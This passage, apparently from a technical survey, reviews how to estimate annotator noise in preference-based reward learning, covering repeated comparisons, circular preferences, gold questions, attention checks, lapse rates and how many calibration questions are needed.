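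An annotator can also repeat the same mistake consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and would pass a test-retest check while judging the wrong thing. Annotators can also be consistent with themselves but agree much less with each other. In Qiu and colleagues' study, annotators gave exactly the same rating on 19 of 24 repeats when judging similarity of meaning and on 18 of 24 when judging similarity of form, and no rating moved by more than one point on the five-point scale. Yet agreement between annotators was much lower for meaning (0.33) than for form (0.61) on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) presents a tool that combines agreement with oneself and agreement with others in one reliability score, with an adjustable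 weight. This can lower the score of someone who consistently misreads the instructions, but also of someone who reads them correctly and has unusual preferences.

Position effects can raise or lower agreement, depending on whether the answers swap sides on the repeat. Suppose an annotator picks the left of two equally good answers 80% of the time. If the layout stays the same, the annotator agrees with themselves on 68% of repeats, and the formula gives βΔ = 1.39 when the true value is zero. If the answers swap sides, agreement falls to 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. The formula then has no solution, because independent noise alone can't push expected agreement below 50%. Repeating some pairs in the same layout and some with the sides swapped lets the learner estimate the position effect and βΔ separately.

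Position is likely to matter most when the choice is close. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tests this on an automated judge, JEV, which compared 27,367 pairs of statements in both orders. Swapping the statements changed the winner in 37% of the pairs where JEV was least confident, and in none where it gave its choice a probability above 95%. People may behave differently, but the choice model predicts the same pattern, since a small bias towards one position can reverse only a close decision.

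### Circular preferences as a substitute

A learner can also look for inconsistency without repeating a question. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards fits all three answers. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposed measuring annotator consistency by the share of triples without such a cycle. This avoids paying for a second round of answers and reduces the risk that tired annotators will relax their standards on the repeats.

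The table compares the two checks, using a pair with a reward gap of 1 and a triple whose items have rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

| Annotator | Switches on a repeated pair | Circular triples |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesser | 50% | 25% |
| Ben (β = 0.5) | 47% | 21% |
| Carla (β = 1) | 39% | 13% |
| Ana (β = 2) | 21% | 3% |

A guesser avoids a circle in six of the eight possible sets of answers. Amidei therefore considers the measure unsuitable when annotators can't declare a tie. That conclusion seems too strong, because Ben produces circles about seven times as often as Ana. But the measure, like repetition, barely distinguishes Ben from a guesser.

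When annotators compare many items with one another, they produce many triples per question. Comparing 80 items in every possible pair takes 3,160 questions and yields 82,160 triples, though these overlap and are not independent evidence. When JEV did this, 639 of the triples (0.8%) were circles. A dataset with only two answers to each prompt contains no triples.

Circular answers can also produce an explicit estimate of the error rate. *A Bayesian Mallows approach to non-transitive pair comparison data* (2017) assumes that each person has a hidden ranking of the items and sometimes gives an answer that contradicts it. The probability of a mistake is the same for every pair in one version of the model, and depends on how similar the items are in the other, as in the logistic choice model. According to *BayesMallows* (2019), which describes software for fitting such models, the two versions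 gave very similar results, and the software includes only the one with constant errors. That version is convenient for estimating an overall error rate, but it doesn't show whether a person makes mistakes mainly on close calls or equally often on all pairs.

Preferences can form a circle even without noise, for example when someone prefers A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its tone and C to A for its brevity. Amidei warns that this is likely when the instructions ask about something as broad as overall quality, as many chatbot comparisons do. But an annotator who always prefers the longer answer will never produce a circle, even if the long answers are bad.

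### Separating errors from preferences

True-and-error models use repeated choices to distinguish a mistake from a real change of preference. They developed from work by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in 1971. Early versions often assumed one error rate for all questions, while later ones let it vary. In *Individual true and error model* (2020), each choice has its own error rate between 0 and 0.5.

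Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, describes the basic design. A person answers the same question twice within a block of questions, with other questions in between, and does this again in later blocks, perhaps on different days. The model assumes that the true preference stays fixed within a block but can change between blocks. Let q be the probability that the person truly prefers B in a given block, and e the probability of an error. The possible pairs of answers then have these probabilities:

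P(B, then B) = q(1 − e)² + (1 − q)e²

P(A, then A) = (1 − q)(1 − e)² + qe²

P(A, then B) = P(B, then A) = e(1 − e).

Adding the first two gives (1 − e)² + e², which is the agreement formula with p = 1 − e. The probability q cancels out, so agreement within a block measures error even if the person's preference changes from one block to the next.

In an example from Birnbaum, q = 0.63 and e = 0.11, so the person agrees with themselves 80% of the time within a block but only 52% of the time between blocks. The agreement formula gives βΔ = 2.09 for repeats within blocks and 0.41 for repeats between blocks. The between-block estimate is lower because it counts every change of preference as noise. The design also lets us check the model, which predicts that switches from A to B within a block are as common as switches from B to A.

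Some people seem to change their preferences in this way. Birnbaum cites earlier experiments in which individuals reversed all twenty choices from one block to another, which would be extraordinarily unlikely if each answer varied independently. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, disputed the statistical tests Birnbaum had used to show that choices are not independent. They argued that the tests had unknown false-positive rates and that the results did not replicate within the same participant, which Birnbaum denied. A learner can estimate β without resolving this dispute by using only repeats within a block, where both accounts allow independent errors. It then has to rely on filler questions to keep people from remembering their answers.

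The same method can test whether circular preferences are real. The researcher asks about each of the three pairs in a triple twice per block, then estimates how often the person truly holds each pattern of preferences, allowing for errors. *Risky decision making*, a 2016 study of choices between gambles, found that very few participants, if any, had truly circular preferences. If the same is true when people compare chatbot answers, most circles in the data come from errors, and a learner can reasonably use them to estimate noise.

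## Comparisons whose answer or reward gap is known

Repeated comparisons show how often annotators contradict themselves, but someone who consistently misreads the instructions will still answer consistently. Anchor comparisons can catch this mistake because their answer or reward gap is known in advance. Crowdsourcing platforms call them gold, golden or control questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) describes them as a fundamental and widely used method of quality control.

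An annotator's answers to anchor comparisons can be used to estimate their accuracy if only the better item is known, and to estimate β if the reward gap is also known.

### From accuracy to β

If an annotator picks the better item in a share p of anchors that all have reward gap Δ, dividing the log odds by the gap gives

β = ln(p / (1 − p)) / Δ.

An annotator who is right 90% of the time has log odds of ln 9 ≈ 2.2. If the reward gap is 1, then β = 2.2 and the annotator is slightly more consistent than Ana, but if the gap is 4, then β = 0.55 and the annotator is about as noisy as Ben.

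| Anchors answered correctly | β if Δ = 1 | β if Δ = 2 | β if Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.47 | 0.74 |

Accuracy alone is enough to rank annotators who answered the same anchors. It can give the wrong ranking if they answered different ones, because Ben is as accurate on pairs with a gap of 4 as Ana is on pairs with a gap of 1.

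Pass marks have the same problem. *DARC* (2026), which proposes a way for language models to account for disagreement between users, describes a human evaluation that excludes annotators who miss, for example, more than 20% of the gold items. If the items are comparisons, a 20% error rate corresponds to β = 1.39 when the reward gap is 1 and β = 0.35 when it is 4. Ben would usually fail a test with gaps of 1 and pass one with gaps of 4.

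### A reference pair for every annotator

In *Active teacher selection for reward learning*, Rachel Freedman and colleagues estimate β for a group of annotators who share a reward function. Every annotator answers the same pair, and the learner needs to know only which item is better. If P is the share of answers in which an annotator picks the worse item, the estimate is

β̂ = ln(1/P − 1).

The derivation rescales the reward so that the worse item has a reward of 0 and the better one 1, and rescales β to compensate. Because the gap is now 1, the estimate β̂ is the log odds of a correct answer. If the learner also knows the gap in the original units, it divides β̂ by that gap to estimate the original β.

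Setting the rewards of two reference items in this way means that a pair with a known answer also has a known reward gap, by definition. That gap becomes the unit of reward, and a new annotator can be placed on the same scale by comparing the same two items. The method assumes that all annotators see the same difference between the items.

Freedman and colleagues tested the procedure on two simulated annotators with β = 0.01 and β = 1. They rescaled each pair of estimates so that the larger one equalled 1, and found a mean squared error of 0.061 over 100 simulations. This corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25, which is small compared with the difference between the two annotators but 25 times the true value for the noisier one. The rescaling also sets the better annotator's estimate to the true value whenever the ranking is correct. People might remember and copy their earlier answers,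 which the simulated annotators can't do.

The same paper applies the formula to COVID-19 tests, treating each test as an annotator that compares a healthy patient with an infected one. Its estimates of β are 0.36 for a symptom survey, 1.32 for an antigen test and 2.54 for a laboratory (RT-PCR) test. For a pair with a reward gap of 1, these values give accuracies of 59%, 79% and 93%. But the rewards in the simulated vaccine trial range from 0.5 for a fever to 8 for no symptoms. With that gap of 7.5, a β of 0.36 would make the survey 94% accurate instead of 59%.

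### Making anchors

The most common source of anchors is agreement among experts or other trusted annotators. *BenchPreS* (2026), a benchmark of whether language models apply a user's remembered preferences only when appropriate, had three people label each case and kept only the cases where all three agreed. This gives a known answer, assuming the unanimous label is correct, but not a known reward gap.

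An answer key based on unanimous answers can still be wrong. Three annotators with β = 1 will agree on 25% of exact ties by chance. On pairs with a gap of 0.5, they agree 29% of the time, and 18% of those unanimous answers are wrong. Wrong keys lower the estimated β more for careful annotators than for noisy ones. If 5% of the keys are wrong and every gap is 1, Ana's estimated β falls from 2 to 1.68, while Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

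AI judges are a cheaper source of answers, but they can be least reliable on the questions that matter most. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) studied AI evaluators that favour their own writing. People agreed with the gold labels from a group of AI judges 80.2% of the time, but only 43.8% of the time on cases of suspected bias, the study's main focus.

A developer can also make an anchor by damaging a good answer, for instance by deleting two of its facts. The original is then better as long as nothing else has changed and people value those facts. The developer knows how many facts were deleted, but not necessarily how much the reward fell. If the reward is linear and each fact is worth 0.5, deleting two creates a gap of 1. If the value of a fact is unknown, the learner knows only that deleting four creates twice the gap of deleting two. The learner can still check the annotator's log odds,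 which should also double. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues cite programmatic gold, an automated way to produce gold questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as using earlier annotations and human audits to decide how to alter items.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, use a stronger and a weaker language model instead. Their method is for chatbot users who compare two answers to their own prompts, where a company can't insert golden questions. It pairs one answer from each model. Let μ be the average share of comparisons in which the population prefers the stronger model, and η the share of questions that a particular user answers attentively. The user then picks the stronger model's answer with probability

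1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

Finding η requires knowing μ as well as which model is better. If a user picks the stronger model 60% of the time, they could be attentive to every question with μ = 0.6, or to only a fifth of the questions with μ = 1. Cai and Li therefore assume μ is known, and suggest estimating it from a few tens of expert labels.

With 50 labels and a true μ of 0.7, such an estimate has a standard error of about 0.065. An error of this size would put η for the same user at 0.38 or 0.74 instead of 0.5. It affects all users in the same direction, so it doesn't change their ranking. A more serious problem is that μ may differ between users. Someone whose prompts are so simple that both models answer them equally well would look inattentive. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account.

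The learner can know every gap exactly if it gives annotators an artificial reward and asks them to apply it. For example, Ben might have to judge answers only by how many facts from a list they include, at one point per fact. Ghosal and colleagues used this kind of calibration in their experiments on fitting β. For comparisons, the maximum-likelihood estimate of β is the value that maximises

Σ [β r(chosen item) − ln(e^(β r(i)) + e^(β r(j)))],

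where r is the artificial reward, i and j are the two items in each comparison, and the sum runs over all the comparisons. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best β is the one at which the model expects the annotator to collect exactly as many points as they did.

Suppose Ben answers 20 comparisons with a reward gap of 1 and gets 12 right, then answers 20 with a gap of 4 and gets 18 right. If each correct answer earns points equal to its gap, he scores 12 × 1 + 18 × 4 = 84 out of 100. Under the model, his expected score is 20σ(β) + 80σ(4β), which equals 84 when β ≈ 0.53. Using his overall accuracy of 75% and the average gap of 2.5 would instead give β ≈ 0.44, because accuracy doesn't increase linearly with the gap.

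This method assumes that people can adopt a reward on request and will be as consistent with it as with their own preferences. Counting facts is a different task from comparing two answers, and the estimate is in points, which the learner must convert into units of the real reward. Ghosal and colleagues say they chose the method for its simplicity and that it may be difficult to use in some settings. In their simulations of people with systematic biases, the fitted β varied little between rewards when the people were short-sighted but more when they were over-optimistic, so a value fitted to one reward may not suit another.

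### Golden questions and bonuses

Annotators may also change their effort in response to the test. Liu, Cai and colleagues model this as a game between a company and an annotator. In their version for comparisons, the annotator chooses β between 0 and 1, where a higher value takes more effort, and the company can't observe the choice. The company pays a base wage, plus a bonus if the maximum-likelihood estimate of β from n golden questions passes a threshold. The annotator knows this rule and weighs expected pay against effort.

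If annotators had a fixed β above the threshold, an annotator's chance of failing through bad luck would fall exponentially as n grew. But a more precise test also lets annotators reduce their effort until they are just above the threshold and still be almost sure of the bonus. To keep effort at the level it wants, the company must move the threshold closer to that level, so some annotators who work hard enough will still fail.

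Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that the variance of the test result then falls only as 1/√(n log n), and that no bonus rule of this kind can guarantee a faster rate. If this rate held exactly, increasing the golden questions from 25 to 100 would reduce a 10% failure rate to about 4%, whereas an exponential rate would reduce it to 0.01%. Paying annotators in proportion to their average score brings the company closer to the ideal outcome as n grows, but gives it less control over their effort.

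The authors draw two criteria for golden questions from this model:

- **The answer should be nearly certain.** If people are evenly split on a question, a careful annotator may pick either side, and the answer reveals nothing about effort.
- **The format and distribution should match the ordinary questions.** Otherwise annotators can recognise the golden questions and save their effort for them.

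They recommend using a few tens of golden questions, or up to a hundred, because annotators can game a smaller set more easily.

To find suitable questions, they run a trained reward model on the unlabelled pairs and select those with predicted choice probabilities furthest from 50%. Human experts can then check the selection. In most of the six datasets tested, a 27-billion-parameter reward model's predictions matched the human label on more than 90% of pairs in the most certain tenth. Results were similar for two smaller models.

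This selection satisfies the first criterion better than the second, because the most certain pairs are easier than ordinary ones. The reward model could also estimate each pair's reward gap, but the scale of its rewards depends on the noise of the annotators who labelled its training data.

Ninety people recruited through Prolific, a platform for online studies, then picked the safer of two chatbot answers in a series of questions. Each person answered seven ordinary questions and two golden ones, and earned a bonus worth half the base pay if both golden answers were right. For 45 people, the golden questions looked like the ordinary ones. The other 45 saw the same two golden questions with an added instruction to select a particular answer.

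| Golden questions | Accuracy on ordinary questions after passing | After failing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions were better at separating good annotators from bad ones, as the theory predicts. But the two differences are only 4.1 points apart, and with 45 people in each group and seven ordinary questions per person, that gap could easily be due to chance. The ordinary questions also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether golden questions predict performance on close comparisons.

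Two questions are also far fewer than the paper recommends, and these two were extremely easy. A reward model gave the right answers a probability above 99.99%, which means a reward gap of at least 9.2. An annotator with β = 0.5 on that model's scale would get each question right 99% of the time. Such easy questions can catch people who aren't reading, but they would hardly distinguish Ben from Ana.

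### Failures and remedies

Annotators may learn to recognise anchors. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues warn that workers can flag gold questions when a small pool keeps recurring, and that browser plugins can help them alert each other. If Ben recognises half of his anchors and answers those perfectly, his accuracy on pairs with a gap of 1 rises from 62% to 81%, and his estimated β rises from 0.5 to 1.46. Anchors are harder to recognise if they are disguised and drawn from a large pool, which programmatic gold makes cheaper to build. The learner can also compare accuracy on new and old anchors. If annotators do much better on the old ones, the answers have probably leaked.

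Some systems use visible gold, which means that after workers submit an answer, they learn that the question was a test and how well they did. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues tried this with workers who drew boxes around faces in photographs. The average overlap with the correct boxes was 73.7% without visible gold and 75.5% with it. The overlap reached 79.3% in an improved design with a running score, bonuses, and a rule that blocked workers who kept failing.

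Visible gold can therefore improve the data while making β harder to estimate. If annotators work harder once they see the feedback, an estimate from their later answers will be too high for the earlier ones. The face study also found that quality declined over time in the groups that received no gold or received it only at the start, but held steady when gold questions continued. A sensible remedy is to keep testing throughout and estimate β separately for each period. The improved design was based on a schedule with many tests at first and about one question in twenty later, which requires far fewer tests than a constant high rate.

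Feedback can also change what annotators say they prefer. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) notes that training can bias results towards the examples used. In reward learning, annotators who see the developer's answer key may start to report the developer's preferences instead of their own. Hidden anchors avoid this, but visible ones let workers object when a key is wrong, which Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues consider an advantage.

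Anchors are often easier than the real task, because developers choose them for their clear answers. Ben is right 88% of the time on anchors with a gap of 4, but only 56% of the time on ordinary pairs with a gap of 0.5. Knowing the gaps corrects for this difference in accuracy only if β is the same on anchors as on ordinary pairs, where differences may be harder to notice. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues recommend gold questions that represent the whole dataset, including edge cases and ambiguous items, which conflicts with the advice to use only near-certain answers. A compromise is to include anchors with several known gaps and check whether one value of β fits them all.

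Questions about values may have no right answer to use as an anchor. *BenchPreS* excluded such cases, including unusual formatting that some people find easier to read and others find inappropriate in a formal message. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Humans Help LLMs* that checking annotators against experts works poorly for preferences because people can legitimately disagree. If 70% of people prefer one answer and 30% the other, a careful annotator and a careful expert drawn at random from this population will agree only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for someone guessing at random.

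Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking whether annotators agree with themselves, which requires no agreed answer. For ambiguous tasks, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues suggest accepting more than one answer as correct, but a question can't be used to estimate β if either choice is correct. A narrower instruction can sometimes create a right answer, as when Liu, Cai and colleagues asked which response was safer instead of which was better. But an annotator who judges safety consistently may still be much noisier about tone or politics.

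## Easy questions and careless errors

Some errors have nothing to do with how close a comparison is. Annotators occasionally press the wrong button, lose concentration or answer without reading, and a wider reward gap doesn't prevent this. With β alone, the choice model predicts that errors vanish as the gap grows. To allow for carelessness, researchers add the lapse rate λ, the share of questions that an annotator answers at random:

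P(correct) = (1 − λ)σ(βΔ) + λ/2.

The annotator follows the usual choice model on most questions but guesses on a fraction λ of them. In the choice model, β governs errors on close calls. Half the guesses are wrong, so the overall error rate never falls below λ/2, however large the reward gap between the two options.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) assumes a 10% chance (λ = 0.1) that a person comparing two short video clips answers at random, on the grounds that people keep making some mistakes however large the difference in reward. The assumption also limits the influence of any single answer. The model gives every answer a probability between 5% and 95%, so one answer can multiply the odds between two hypotheses by at most 19.

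Simulated annotators often have both kinds of error. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) included an annotator with perfect judgement but flipped 10% of its answers. This is equivalent to guessing at random 20% of the time (λ = 0.2), because half of all guesses are right. Two learning methods that did fairly well with correct labels often did poorly with this annotator and with another that had β = 1 and never lapsed. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) drew β between 0.1 and 10 and a separate mistake rate between 0 and 20%, which produced overall error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) still follows the *B-Pref* design and flips labels at a constant rate on top of its other noise.

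Models of real annotators usually keep only one parameter, and *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes β alone as the most common choice in reward learning. Liu, Wang and colleagues instead assume that an annotator either considers a question carefully or answers at random. Liu, Cai and colleagues present these two models as alternatives.

### Separating carelessness from poor judgement

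Suppose Dan judges as well as Ana (β = 2) but answers a fifth of the questions at random. Ella reads every question but judges less accurately (β = 1.415). On a pair with a reward gap of 1, both are right about 80% of the time.

| Reward gap | Dan's errors (β = 2, λ = 0.2) | Ella's errors (β = 1.415, λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31.5% | 33.0% |
| 1 | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 1.4% |

No number of answers at a gap of 1 can separate them. The expected difference reaches two standard errors after about 3,900 answers at a gap of 0.5, and after about 50 at a gap of 3.

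Researchers in psychophysics, who study how perception depends on physical stimuli, have the same problem. They fit a curve to the share of correct answers at each stimulus strength. Stimulus strength corresponds to the reward gap, and the steepness of the curve to β. Palamedes Toolbox's *Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a guide to software for fitting such curves, simulates 3,000 answers from an observer who never lapses. The observer is right between 62% and 85% of the time, depending on stimulus strength. The best fit has an error floor of about 10%, although the true floor is zero. Curves with floors of 0%, 7% and 10% match the data almost equally well and diverge only for stimuli stronger than any in the simulation. The guide recommends adding "free trials", which are so easy that an error is almost certainly a lapse.

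Fisher information shows what each kind of question contributes. The table assumes λ = 0.1, and each column treats the other parameter as known.

| βΔ | Errors | Information about λ | Information about log β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 16% | 1.09 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 6.6% | 3.76 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 5.2% | 5.00 | 0.004 |

Very easy questions are best for measuring λ but provide almost no information about β. Moderately easy questions are best for measuring β, though lapses lower the optimal βΔ from about 2.4 to about 2.0.

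A calibration set needs both moderate and very easy questions, even if the goal is only to estimate β. Suppose the learner can ask 100 questions, some moderate (βΔ = 2) and the rest very easy (βΔ = 6), and has no prior knowledge of λ. The estimate of log β is then most precise when about 32 of the questions are very easy. The learner uses the answers to those questions to estimate how many errors on the moderate ones are due to carelessness.

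### What one careless error does to β

A learner that ignores lapses treats every error as poor judgement. Suppose Ana gets 88 of 100 pairs right at a gap of 1 and all 100 right at a gap of 4. The maximum-likelihood estimate of β is 2.0. If she presses the wrong button on one of the easy pairs, the estimate falls to 1.69. With β = 2, the model gives such an error a probability of about 1 in 3,000, so a lower β fits the data better overall, even though it fits the pairs at a gap of 1 worse.

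Making the easy questions easier makes this worse. If their gap is 10 instead of 4, the same slip cuts the estimate to 1.27, because each error pulls β down roughly in proportion to the gap. When the learner also fits λ, the estimate in the original example moves only from 2.0 to 2.07.

Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The Psychometric Function I*, give a similar example from vision research. An observer tries to detect a stimulus at six strengths. At the greatest strength, the observer answers the first 49 trials correctly, then blinks on the 50th and guesses wrong. This one error reduces the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560 if the researcher assumes no lapses, but the slope is 1.062 if the researcher also fits the lapse rate.

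In Wichmann and Hill's simulations, ignoring lapses led to slope estimates up to 30% too low. Collecting more answers didn't reduce the bias, and it made the wrong estimate look more precise. They recommend fitting the error floor but limiting it to between 0% and 6% (λ between 0 and 0.12). Fixing the floor at a small positive value worked well only if the true floor was within about one percentage point of it. A standard setting such as Christiano and colleagues' 10% lapse rate, which gives a 5% floor, is therefore safer than zero for many annotators but can still bias β.

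In *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, Prins reports that he could not replicate the claim that fitting λ removes the bias. Large biases remained, especially when an adaptive method chose each stimulus based on earlier answers. An active reward learner also chooses questions this way, and it tends to prefer close comparisons, which provide little information about λ. The learner therefore needs to ask some very easy questions as well as include λ in its model.

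### How many very easy questions

If an annotator's error rate on very easy questions is e, the probability of seeing at least one error in n questions is 1 − (1 − e)^n. The learner needs 59 questions for this probability to reach 95% if e is 5% (λ = 0.1), and 149 if e is 2% (λ = 0.04).

A perfect score on a short test is weak evidence that an annotator rarely lapses. An annotator who lapses on 28% of questions, and then guesses at random between two answers, has an error rate of 14%. That annotator still has a 5% chance of answering 20 questions without a mistake, so the learner can't rule out a lapse rate that high.

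If 30 people answer five very easy questions each, pooling their answers gives the learner 150 with which to estimate a typical lapse rate. Palamedes Toolbox recommends a hierarchical model, in which each person's estimate borrows from the others'. But very different groups can have the same average. An average error rate of 5% could mean that everyone lapses on a tenth of the questions, or that a tenth of the annotators guess every time. The learner should discard the guessers' answers in the second group, but has no reason to discard anyone's in the first.

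The questions also have to be easy enough for the particular annotator. Lapses aside, Ana would almost never err at a gap of 4, but Ben would err 12% of the time. To keep errors of judgement below 0.2%, a question needs βΔ of at least 6.2, which means a gap of 3.1 for Ana and 12.4 for Ben. A pair in which one answer is gibberish might be easy enough for both.

### Attention checks, catch questions and natural comparisons

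Like an undisguised golden question, the simplest attention check tells the annotator to select a particular answer. Failing it is good evidence of inattention. But someone who skims ordinary answers may still notice the instruction, so the error rate on these checks could be much lower than the true error floor.

Researchers often use attention checks only to decide whose data to discard. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of its 972 main judgements because of failed attention checks, incomplete response pairs or other abnormal behaviour. A single total for all these reasons can't be used to estimate λ. Pass marks on short tests are also unreliable. On a two-question test, someone who guesses every answer passes 25% of the time, and Dan passes 81% of the time.

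Another kind of catch question pairs an item with itself. In their study of similarity ratings, Qiu and colleagues hid two such pairs among each annotator's ordinary ones. The annotators gave identical answers the top score in 46 of 48 ratings. The other two ratings were one point lower and came from the same person judging the same pair.

Pairs of identical answers can be used to check similarity ratings because they have an obvious right score. In a preference comparison, their reward gap is zero, so neither choice is wrong and the annotator's choice provides no information about λ. The annotator needs an option such as "about the same", and even then the check tests only whether they notice that the answers match.

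Natural easy comparisons are harder to recognise because they look like ordinary questions. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, asked people to compare short clips of a delivery vehicle moving around a grid. Some clips showed it hitting a sheep, which was clearly bad in this task. The researchers removed 58 of 143 participants for failing a comprehension survey, then another 35 who had ever preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one.

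Excluding people for a single error is a harsh rule when they see many such comparisons. An annotator with a 2% error rate would have an 18% chance of getting at least one of ten wrong. The rule also can't distinguish inattention from a misunderstanding of the task, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge. Repeating the missed comparison later would help tell them apart. Someone with λ = 0.1 has only about a 5% chance of missing it again, but someone who thinks the vehicle should collect sheep will probably repeat the mistake.

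Knox and colleagues then added a lapse rate, λ, to three choice models of the remaining 50 people's 1,812 preferences. It made no difference to prediction error in any of them. This is weak evidence against including λ in general, because the filter had already removed anyone with an obvious lapse. A single λ also would not capture an annotator who reads every answer but regularly overlooks one kind of flaw.

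### Easy to answer but hard to predict

In Bıyık and colleagues' work on robots, an "easy question" is one with a high expected information gain, so the robot can't already predict the answer. Suppose a robot knows only that a person wants it to move at between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 would split the possibilities in half, but the person could hardly tell the speeds apart.

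The researchers tested expected information gain against volume removal with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people using a real robot. In each task, participants answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, without knowing which rule had chosen which question. They rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

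A very easy calibration question, like the earlier one-sided question about completeness and brevity, would score close to zero under this rule. Bıyık and colleagues also derive a stopping rule, which ends the session when no remaining question would provide enough information to justify asking it. A learner using it could stop without measuring λ. Their appendix extends the method to an unknown β, but the score still counts only information about the reward weights. They list the accuracy of the assumed choice model as a limitation and suggest learning a model for each user.

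### Are easy questions worth the cost?

Very easy questions can use up answers that could have taught the learner about the reward, and Prins agrees that a method aimed at measuring λ precisely will waste many questions. His alternative, the psi-marginal method, keeps λ in the model but scores each question only by how much it would reduce uncertainty about the quantities of interest. It asks a near-certain question only when this is the best way to improve those estimates. Developers who use golden questions with near-certain answers may already have much of the data they need to estimate λ.

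The choice of questions may also annoy annotators. Bıyık and colleagues cite earlier findings that difficult questions can frustrate people, and their own participants rated the easier questions favourably, though these still required a real choice. Fifty-nine obvious comparisons in a row could bore people enough to raise the lapse rate being measured. Spreading them among ordinary questions would reduce this risk.

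The objection about cost is strongest when the learner plans to ask only close comparisons. Near a tie, the model simplifies to

P(correct) ≈ 1/2 + (1 − λ)βΔ/4,

so a lapse rate of 10% has the same effect as a β that is 10% lower. The learner can fit a single reduced β and ignore the distinction. It would then go wrong mainly on wide gaps, for instance by treating Dan's answer to an obvious question as more reliable than it is.

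## How many calibration questions are needed

The number of calibration questions depends on how precisely the learner needs to know β and on what it gives up by asking them. Start with precision, and suppose that the annotator never lapses and that the learner knows every reward gap. One answer then gives at most 0.44 units of information about log β. Information adds up over answers, so after n answers at the best gap the standard error is

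SE(log β) ≈ 1/√(0.44n) ≈ 1.5/√n.

A standard error of 0.20 means that the estimate of β is typically off by about 20%.

| Questions | Standard error of log β | 95% interval if β = 1 | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.39 to 2.55 | 42% |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.52 to 1.94 | 18% |
| 57 | 0.20 | 0.68 to 1.48 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.74 to 1.34 | 0.02% |

Large differences between annotators take few questions to detect. Ana's β is four times Ben's, and the expected difference between their estimates reaches two standard errors after about 10 questions each. Separating Ana from Carla, whose β is half of Ana's, takes 38 questions each, and separating two annotators whose β values differ by 20% takes about 550 each.

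The formula is only approximate for short tests. With 20 questions at the best gap, an annotator who makes one mistake gets an estimate 23% above the true β, and one who makes two gets an estimate 8% below it, with no possible values in between. The 18% of annotators who make no mistakes get an infinite estimate. A prior on β keeps the estimate finite. If data from other annotators show that log β has a standard deviation of 0.5, a prior based on them provides about as much information as nine questions.

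Leek, Hanna and Marshall (1992), in *Estimation of psychometric functions from adaptive tracking procedures*, found a similar problem in simulated perception tests. Some short runs produced an infinitely steep curve. Even without those runs, steepness estimates were too high on average after 50 or 100 trials and became accurate only from about 200. Their correction formula implies that, when the observer chooses between two options, a true steepness of 1 is estimated as about 1.45 after 50 trials and 1.25 after 100. Their task was harder than estimating β from known gaps because they also had to estimate the curve's position. In the choice model that position is fixed, since every annotator picks each option 50% of the time when the gap is zero.

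### The cost of badly chosen gaps

The learner needs 57 questions for a standard error of 0.20 only if every question has the ideal gap for that annotator, which depends on the unknown β. The table shows how many it needs for the same precision with other gaps.

| Reward gaps used | Ana (β = 2) | Ben (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.2 (ideal for Ana) | 57 | about 300 |
| All 4.8 (ideal for Ben) | about 4,000 | 57 |
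| All 2.4 | 134 | 98 |
| Half 1.2, half 4.8 | 112 | 96 |

Making gaps too wide is a worse mistake than making them too narrow, because a careful annotator hardly ever errs on wide ones. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) found the same pattern among real crowdworkers. Good workers did significantly better than poor ones on harder tasks, but there was very little difference on easy ones. If the learner has to choose its questions in advance, mixing two gaps is slightly better than using a single gap in between.

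Adjusting the gap while learning about the annotator works better still. Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, measured the benefit in simulated vision tests of 60 to 120 trials. They estimated the threshold, the stimulus strength at which an observer reaches a given accuracy, often 75%. In the choice model, an annotator is right 75% of the time at a gap of 1.1/β, so measuring that threshold also gives β.

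After 120 trials, the two best adaptive methods, one of which was Prins's psi-marginal method, were 3.6 times as precise as a fixed set of stimulus strengths. The middle half of their estimates covered a range of about 15% of the threshold. This is close to the 19% that the formula above predicts for 120 ideally chosen comparisons, although the simulated vision curves had a different shape from the choice model's.

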